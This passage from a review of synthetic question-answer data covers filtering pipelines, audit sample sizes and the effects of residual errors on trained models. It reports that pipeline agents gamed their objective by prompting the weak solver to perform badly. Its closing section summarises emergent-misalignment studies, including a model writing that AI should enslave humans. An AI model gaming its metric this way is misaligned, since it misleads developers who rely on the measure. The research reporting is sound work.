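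Kulikov and colleagues trained the weak solver on these 1,300 questions and, for comparison, on 1,300 questions from one-pass generation that had gone through the same quality check. They tested the results on 100 new questions of each kind:

| Training data | Score on one-pass questions | Score on Autodata questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3.5-4B) | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| One-pass generation | 0.727 | 0.500 |
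| Autodata | 0.774 | 0.632 |

Training on the Autodata questions gave better results on both tests. But Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and rubrics, checked them, scored the answers during training and graded the final test. Some of the gain may therefore come from the trained model learning to write answers that Kimi-K2.6 scores highly.

A second experiment, on law, partly answers this objection. It used PRBench-Legal, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, and GPT-5 graded the answers. The weak solver's score rose from 0.280 to 0.441 with Autodata and to 0.377 with one-pass generation. The legal version worked differently because the one-pass questions were too hard, and a judge without fixed thresholds had to make them easier. The result is good evidence that the data was useful, but it doesn't show what share of the questions contained errors.

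The difficulty rule doesn't test truth either, but it gives some protection, because a strong solver from another company is unlikely to score 0.65 on a rubric that is mostly wrong. A rubric with a few false criteria can still pass, because the strong solver can lose 35% of the points and satisfy the rule. Kimi-K2.6's instructions for the quality check cover leaked answers, questions that need only recall, badly designed rubrics and wrong category labels, but not whether the reference answer is correct.

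A faulty question can even widen the gap between the strong and weak solvers. Question (c), "How long had the ferry been running when the span was strengthened?", has no correct answer but is paired with the false answer of 94 years. If both solvers have the dates, and the strong solver subtracts 1874 from 1968 while the weak solver gets the subtraction wrong, the gap is large and the rule accepts the question.

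The agents also found ways around the goal. In some cases they changed the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widened the gap without improving the question. Kulikov and colleagues partly fixed this by giving the agents less freedom.

*S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) selects questions that are hard to research but still answerable. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a question and answers it twice, first from the original documents and then from 40 documents that a keyword search returns. The pipeline keeps the question if the two answers share enough words. This reasonably tests whether a search can find the evidence, but the same model writes the question and both answers, so a mistake it repeats would pass.

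Making questions harder can also give them more than one correct answer. Developers often replace names with vague descriptions, so "the Harrow Bridge" might become "a bridge that replaced a ferry", which fits many bridges. In *Marco DeepResearch*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) have a model search for other answers that fit all the clues. If it finds one, another model adds a clue and the search starts again, for up to ten rounds. None of the other pipelines described here searches for alternative answers so directly, though a vote may reveal some.

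### Checking a sample by hand

People have to check some of a pipeline's output to find out which errors its models missed, however many models it uses. The number of question-answer pairs they check limits what they can conclude.

If 3% of the pairs in a dataset are defective, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of containing no defective pairs. So if people check 100 pairs and find no errors, the true rate could still be about 3%.

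For a sample with no errors, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. The limits are higher if the sample contains errors:

| Pairs checked | No defects found | 1 defect found | 3 defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

These limits also apply to published audits, many of which are small. The next table gives the range of error rates that fits each result at 95% confidence, assuming random samples and perfect checkers.

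| Source | Items checked after filtering | Defective | Range that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 300 | 4 | 0.4% to 3.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Fewer than 10 | Up to about 16% |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | About 2,000 | About 15% | 13% to 17% |
| Krishna | 57 | 9 | 8% to 28% |

The rates can't be used to rank the pipelines because the studies applied different standards. Shashidhar and colleagues counted a question as valid only if it was clear, sensible and answerable from the source, and its quotations supported the answer. The figure from Zhang and colleagues covers only whether the answer was correct, and Zhu and colleagues counted clear mismatches between question and answer.

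A program should choose the sample at random from the finished dataset, after all rewriting and filtering. Errors tend to cluster because one garbled passage can spoil every pair written from it, so checking one pair from each of 100 passages usually gives more information than checking ten pairs from each of ten.

Sampling risky groups separately can also help, such as pairs that need arithmetic or that passed by only a majority vote. The developer then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the dataset. If 80% of a dataset passed by unanimous vote and has a 1% error rate, and the other 20% has a 9% error rate, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9% = 2.6%.

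Checkers should have the source passage and answer each question before they see the stored answer, so that a wrong answer like "47 years" doesn't sway them. They also need written instructions to look for false premises, or they may pass question (e) just as a model would. Two people should check at least some of the same pairs, given how much the QGEval annotators disagreed at first. If checkers notice only 80% of defects, a clean sample of 100 is consistent with a defect rate as high as about 3.7%, instead of 3%.

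Checking a smaller sample of the rejected pairs is also useful, because it lets a developer estimate how many good pairs the filters discard. In the example with 10,000 pairs, the round-trip check and the judge with unrelated mistakes together reject 3,440 pairs, of which 1,520 (44%) are good. A developer who finds a share like that could loosen a filter or send some of the rejected pairs to a more accurate judge.

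## What do the remaining errors do to a model trained on the data?

Some defective pairs pass every filter, and their effect seems to depend on what the model is supposed to learn. Wrong answers can do clear harm when the training teaches facts, but they do much less when it builds on a skill the model already partly has, such as solving maths problems. Few experiments isolate the effect of the errors, because most also change the amount, difficulty or style of the data.

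### Training with and without a filter

The most direct test is to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered data. Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They had GPT-4o write new questions targeting the weaknesses behind LLaVA's wrong answers. GPT-4o then rated each new example from 1 to 3, and the filter kept only those rated 3. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on two question sets.

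| Training data | ScienceQA | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 70.7 | 57.0 |
| With unfiltered synthetic data | 72.2 | 58.8 |
| With filtered synthetic data | 73.0 | 63.3 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 61.5 for the filtered OK-VQA model, so removing the filter may have lowered the score by 2.7 points instead of 4.5. In either case, the unfiltered data was better than no synthetic data. Even when all the synthetic examples had the lowest rating, LLaVA scored 57.5 on OK-VQA, slightly above the 57.0 it scored without synthetic data. The bad examples eliminated most of the possible gain, but about 625,000 examples from the original training set probably helped limit the damage.

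OK-VQA may have lost more because synthetic data made up about 17% of the training set in its experiment, compared with 3% in the ScienceQA one. The OK-VQA examples also had computer-generated images, which might not match their questions, and OK-VQA tests knowledge that isn't in the picture. The rejection rate doesn't explain the difference, because the filter had rejected about 29% of the examples for each question set.

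### False answers that reappear in the model

In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) traced a model's false statements back to its training data. The model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was trained on 2,274 conversations about studying abroad, all written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early and fairly weak model. Gemini had no source passages. A program filled in the question templates at random, so some questions were about degrees that don't exist. The quality checks covered format and duplicates but not facts.

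After training, Mistral's answers resembled Gemini's more closely but were worse advice. A judge from another model family rated the original model's answer better on 23 of 50 test questions and the fine-tuned model's better on 9. Hosen then checked answers against official sources for some of the questions on which the judge had given the two models different accuracy scores. The fine-tuned model's answers contained four false statements and the original's contained none. This probably overstates the contrast, because the check skipped questions on which the models' accuracy scores were the same, including any that both got wrong.

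One of the four statements was that international students in Australia can join Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. In general they can't, and their visas require them to hold separate health cover. A training answer contained the same mistake, but with a wait of 12 months. The other matches are looser. The model described how to apply for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford, which has no such degree, and the training data contained invented requirements for a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School.

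To see how common such errors were, Hosen had a judge model check 40 randomly chosen training answers. It found a clear error in 11 of them (28%), or 16 (40%) if less certain cases count. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 55%, and no person checked the judge's verdicts. Even 16% is about as high as the worst residual error rate reported for published pipelines. The study therefore shows what can happen without fact-checking, but provides less evidence about the effects of the few errors that survive a good filter.

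Hosen also describes a decisive test that the study did not run. If the errors in the data caused the decline, the fine-tuned model should do worse only on topics where the training answers were wrong. If it also does worse on topics where those answers were right, something else about the training is the cause.

The remaining errors could make a model hallucinate, because learning new facts can cause hallucinations even when the facts are true. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* cites a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning, and that intensive training on new facts can make them hallucinate more often.

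### Swapping in wrong answers on purpose

A researcher who inserts the errors knows exactly how many there are. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes such an experiment on SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. The experiment replaced the correct answer with a random answer to another question in 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. Separate runs kept the correct answers but added typing errors to the passages. The model's answers are scored out of 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer.

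| Model | No errors | 20% wrong answers | 30% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | 40% with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |

Single results probably vary a lot from run to run. GPT-2 scored eight points higher with typos, which can hardly have caused the improvement, and Llama-2 did better with 40% wrong answers than with 30%. Still, wrong answers lowered every score in the table, while typos had no consistent effect. Grammatical errors in the passages also made little difference.

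A filter that rejects misspelled text but accepts fluent wrong answers therefore removes the less harmful defects. However, the models in this experiment are old or small, and its error rates are much higher than those in data from good pipelines.

### Wrong answers in maths data

For maths, correcting the training answers can make almost no difference. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) had three commercial models answer 1,000 existing questions from each of two maths datasets. Between 82.5% and 95.6% of the answers were correct, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on three versions of each set: all the answers, only the correct answers, and all the answers with the wrong ones replaced by reworded official solutions.

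Across the 12 combinations of answering model, dataset and trained model, removing the wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points on average, and replacing them raised it by about 0.1. In the set with the most errors, 17.5% of the answers were wrong. Llama 3 scored 50.4% after training on all of that set, 50.1% after training on only the correct answers and 50.0% after training on the corrected set. Accuracy in individual combinations changed by up to about two points in either direction, which looks like chance.

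That experiment used sound questions, so it tested only the effect of wrong answers. *SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on model-written problems, some of which made no sense. Gemma-2-27B wrote the problems by altering ones from MATH, a set of competition problems. The smaller Gemma-2-9B tried each problem 16 times. If between 10% and 90% of its attempts reached the answer that came with the problem, the system kept the problem and trained Gemma-2-9B on the successful attempts. Gemma-2-9B's score on the MATH test rose from 38% to 47%.

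Havrilla and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve the problems, and called a problem invalid if Gemini's answer differed from the generator's. The harder a problem was for the small model, the more likely it was to be invalid. Yet hard problems made better training data. With sets of about 33,000 problems, training on problems that the small model solved 20% of the time on average gave a score more than 2.5 points higher than training on problems it solved 80% of the time. They conclude that fine-tuning is robust to potentially high levels of invalid reasoning in the data.

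The experiment shows that the benefit of harder problems outweighed the harm from invalid ones. That harm may still be considerable, and measuring it would require comparing two equally hard sets, one with the invalid problems removed. The filter had also dropped every problem whose stored answer the small model never reached, and those probably included many of the worst ones.

Invalid problems may do more damage when a system writes new problems from them. One version of SPARQ kept adding its hardest problems to the pool it used to write new ones. It reached 44%, while the version that always started from the original human-written problems reached 47%. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that problems written from an invalid problem tend to be invalid too.

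### Synthetic questions against human ones

Synthetic data can also lead to fewer hallucinations than human-written questions do. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, trained Llama 3 8B to answer customers' questions from a Samsung television's manual. One training set had 534 questions written by paid annotators. The others had 416 questions that Llama 3 or GPT-4o wrote from the same sections of the manual. Three annotators read each trained model's answers to 100 questions written by people.

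| Training data | Hallucinated answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (the original Llama 3) | 13 |
| Human questions, answers corrected by a person | 14 |
| Human questions, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 13 |
| Questions and answers by GPT-4o | 9 |
| Questions and answers by Llama 3 | 7 |

The annotators wrote only questions, so a model wrote the answers in every set, and GPT-4o also corrected the synthetic sets. The comparison is therefore not between clean human data and flawed synthetic data. The difference between 7 and 13 out of 100 could easily be chance. If it is real, one possible reason is that the human questions were shorter and more varied, which perhaps made them harder to learn from with only a few hundred examples.

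In the same study, the effect of correcting the answers depended on which model corrected them. Lewis and colleagues measured the share of claims in each trained model's output that the manual supported. The share was 88.0% after training on the uncorrected answers to the human questions, 89.7% after GPT-4o had corrected them, and 82.0% after Llama 3 70B had corrected them, so using the weaker corrector was worse than leaving the errors in.

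### Why the results conflict

Separating facts from skills resolves much of the conflict. A wrong calculation in a maths set contradicts the many correct ones around it, and the model can already do some arithmetic. A false visa rule may be the only example in its set that covers that rule, so nothing there contradicts it. This distinction fits the small effects in the maths experiments, the errors that Hosen's adviser inherited, and the Self-Instruct result, in which GPT-3 learned to follow instructions despite flawed examples. The SQuAD experiment is a partial exception, because finding an answer in a passage is a skill and wrong answers still did harm. However, those wrong answers were random and made up at least a fifth of the total.

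Whether the errors form a pattern probably matters too, because a repeated mistake pushes the model in the same direction each time, unlike random ones. The best example comes from the search-engine pairs that Yandex added to pretraining for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, where answers to questions about age kept including dates nobody asked for, such as "Andrei Tarkovsky was 54 (born April 4, 1932; died December 29, 1986)".

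The trained model copied the habit and sometimes gave the date instead of the answer. When its prompt began with an example that gave Pushkin's year of birth, it answered a question about Lermontov's age with "1814", the year Lermontov was born. With examples that contained no dates, it correctly answered 26.

Ambiguous pairs had a similar effect. One Russian question about crows and their eggs could mean how many they lay, how long they sit on them or when they breed, and its answer in the training data gave the number and the season. The model was later asked how long the eggs take to hatch, and it replied that a crow lays four to six. The Yandex team then had the pairs rewritten in varied styles and contexts, and both problems disappeared on the few examples they tested. They give no error rates, so it's unclear how common either problem was.

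None of the age answers was false, so a check against the source would have passed them all. A developer has to compare question-answer pairs with each other to catch such a pattern. False answers that pass consistency checks are also likely to follow patterns, because the generator repeats them. Filtering therefore leaves fewer errors in the dataset, but each remaining error may do more damage.

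In a small training set, dropping defective pairs leaves less to learn from. Ren and colleagues' strictest set had 825 examples instead of 1,000, which may be why removing wrong answers did slightly worse than replacing them. In a very large set, a single false pair may have little effect. The Yandex team found that useful facts stopped improving benchmark scores when they made up a smaller share of a larger training set, and false facts should lose their effect in the same way. This dilution does not apply to a false statement that the generator repeats across thousands of pairs.

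The training method may also matter. Every experiment so far in this section except Yandex's pretraining used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the stored answer whether or not it is right. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and gets a reward for those that match the stored answer. Suppose the stored answer to question (f), "How many years did the ferry run before the bridge opened?", is 47, and every attempt gives the correct 57. No attempt earns a reward, so with many common methods the model learns nothing from the pair. The pair does harm only if the model sometimes writes 47, because training then rewards the wrong answer.

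In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching wrong answers. Its score on a maths benchmark still rose by about 24 points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for matching correct answers. Llama and OLMo models did not show the same gains, so the training seems to have brought out an ability this Qwen model already had. Rewarding wrong answers would not teach a model facts it doesn't know, such as a company's refund policy.

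### Turning unanswerable questions into useful ones

An unanswerable question can harm or help the model, depending on the answer stored with it. Pairing question (b), "Why did Kolb choose a steel arch?", with an invented reason trains the model to make up reasons. If the stored answer is instead that the passage gives no reason and doesn't mention an arch, the pair trains the model to decline to answer.

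Such errors may have harmed Hosen's adviser, a fine-tuned version of Mistral. Its training data included questions about nonexistent degrees, answered as if the degrees were real. The original Mistral had correctly replied that Stanford offers no undergraduate degree in medicine, but the fine-tuned version explained how to apply for one.

Lewis and colleagues added 100 examples to the 416 pairs written by Llama 3. In each added example, the right response was a form of "I don't know" that also showed that the model had understood the question. The number of test answers without any error rose from 82 to 91 out of 100. Correct refusals rose from 26 to 31, and the model never declined when the manual had the answer. Hallucinations fell from 7 to 6, a change too small to be meaningful.

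Some researchers deliberately produce questions that a document can't answer, much like those a hallucinating generator produces by accident. *ELOQ* (Peng, Nian and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to invent facts that are related to a document but missing from it, and then to write questions about them. These questions closely resemble answerable ones, so they are a good test of whether a model can detect that the document lacks the answer.

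A developer can therefore relabel some rejected questions instead of discarding them. For (b), the new answer would be that the passage doesn't contain the answer. If a question has a false premise, the new answer should correct it. For example, the new answer to (e), "Who designed the bridge, which opened in 1968?", could be "Ines Kolb designed it, but it opened in 1931."

If a round-trip check wrongly rejects question (f), relabelling it as unanswerable would teach the model to refuse a question it should answer. Relabelling is safer when an answerability check, or a second model, also finds no answer in the passage. The passage also has to stay in the training prompt. Without it, the answer "the passage doesn't say" would teach the model to refuse a question it might be able to answer.

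Training data in which the supplied text always contains the answer causes a different problem. The Yandex team found that a model trained on such data relied too heavily on the documents it was given. When the team gave it related documents that did not contain the answer, its scores on factual questions fell by 30% to 40% compared with giving it no documents. The training pairs may all have been correct, so the problem was the lack of examples with irrelevant documents. Adding such examples reduced the loss to 10%.

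### Training on model output over several rounds

Errors can build up when each generation of models trains on text from earlier ones. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*. A verifier that removes bad examples in each round might prevent it, but every practical verifier makes mistakes.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that training on unverified model output can make performance worse, and that selecting examples with an imperfect verifier can prevent this. The paper works out mathematically when selection is enough for a simplified problem, in which a model sorts points into two classes and a verifier selects the generated examples to train on. It also reports both effects in experiments on computing the eigenvalues of matrices and on summarizing news.

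Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, showed for a simple statistical model that training on verified synthetic data helps at first, but that retraining over many rounds gradually moves the model towards what the verifier accepts as correct. Unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and may reverse. They found similar results in experiments with an image generator and a small language model.

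For question-answer data, this suggests that the kinds of error a verifier misses matter more with each round. If it never catches false premises, they can accumulate. A developer who generates pairs once from human-written documents faces little of this risk, and one who repeats the process can reduce it by returning to the original documents each time, much as the better version of SPARQ kept returning to human-written problems.

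### Wrong answers and misaligned behaviour

Training on wrong answers can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans.

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with incorrect advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect advice, the broad misalignment appeared once 25% to 75% of the examples were wrong, depending on the field.

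It seems to take much less wrong data to hurt a model's performance in the field it is trained on than to hurt its broader alignment. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) trained GPT-4o on coding, finance, health and law data, varying the share that was wrong. When 10% to 25% of the data was wrong, the model did much worse in the field it was trained on, but its broader alignment held up.

The residual error rates in published pipelines, roughly 1% to 16%, are below the range in which broad misalignment appeared. A typical leftover error is a wrong date or a failed subtraction, whereas the advice in these experiments was deliberately wrong, and much of it would have hurt anyone who followed it. An unfiltered set like Hosen's, with perhaps 28% to 40% wrong answers, does reach the lower part of the range where misalignment appeared, but Hosen did not test the adviser for it. The effect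 also seems fairly easy to undo, since further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour in the OpenAI study.
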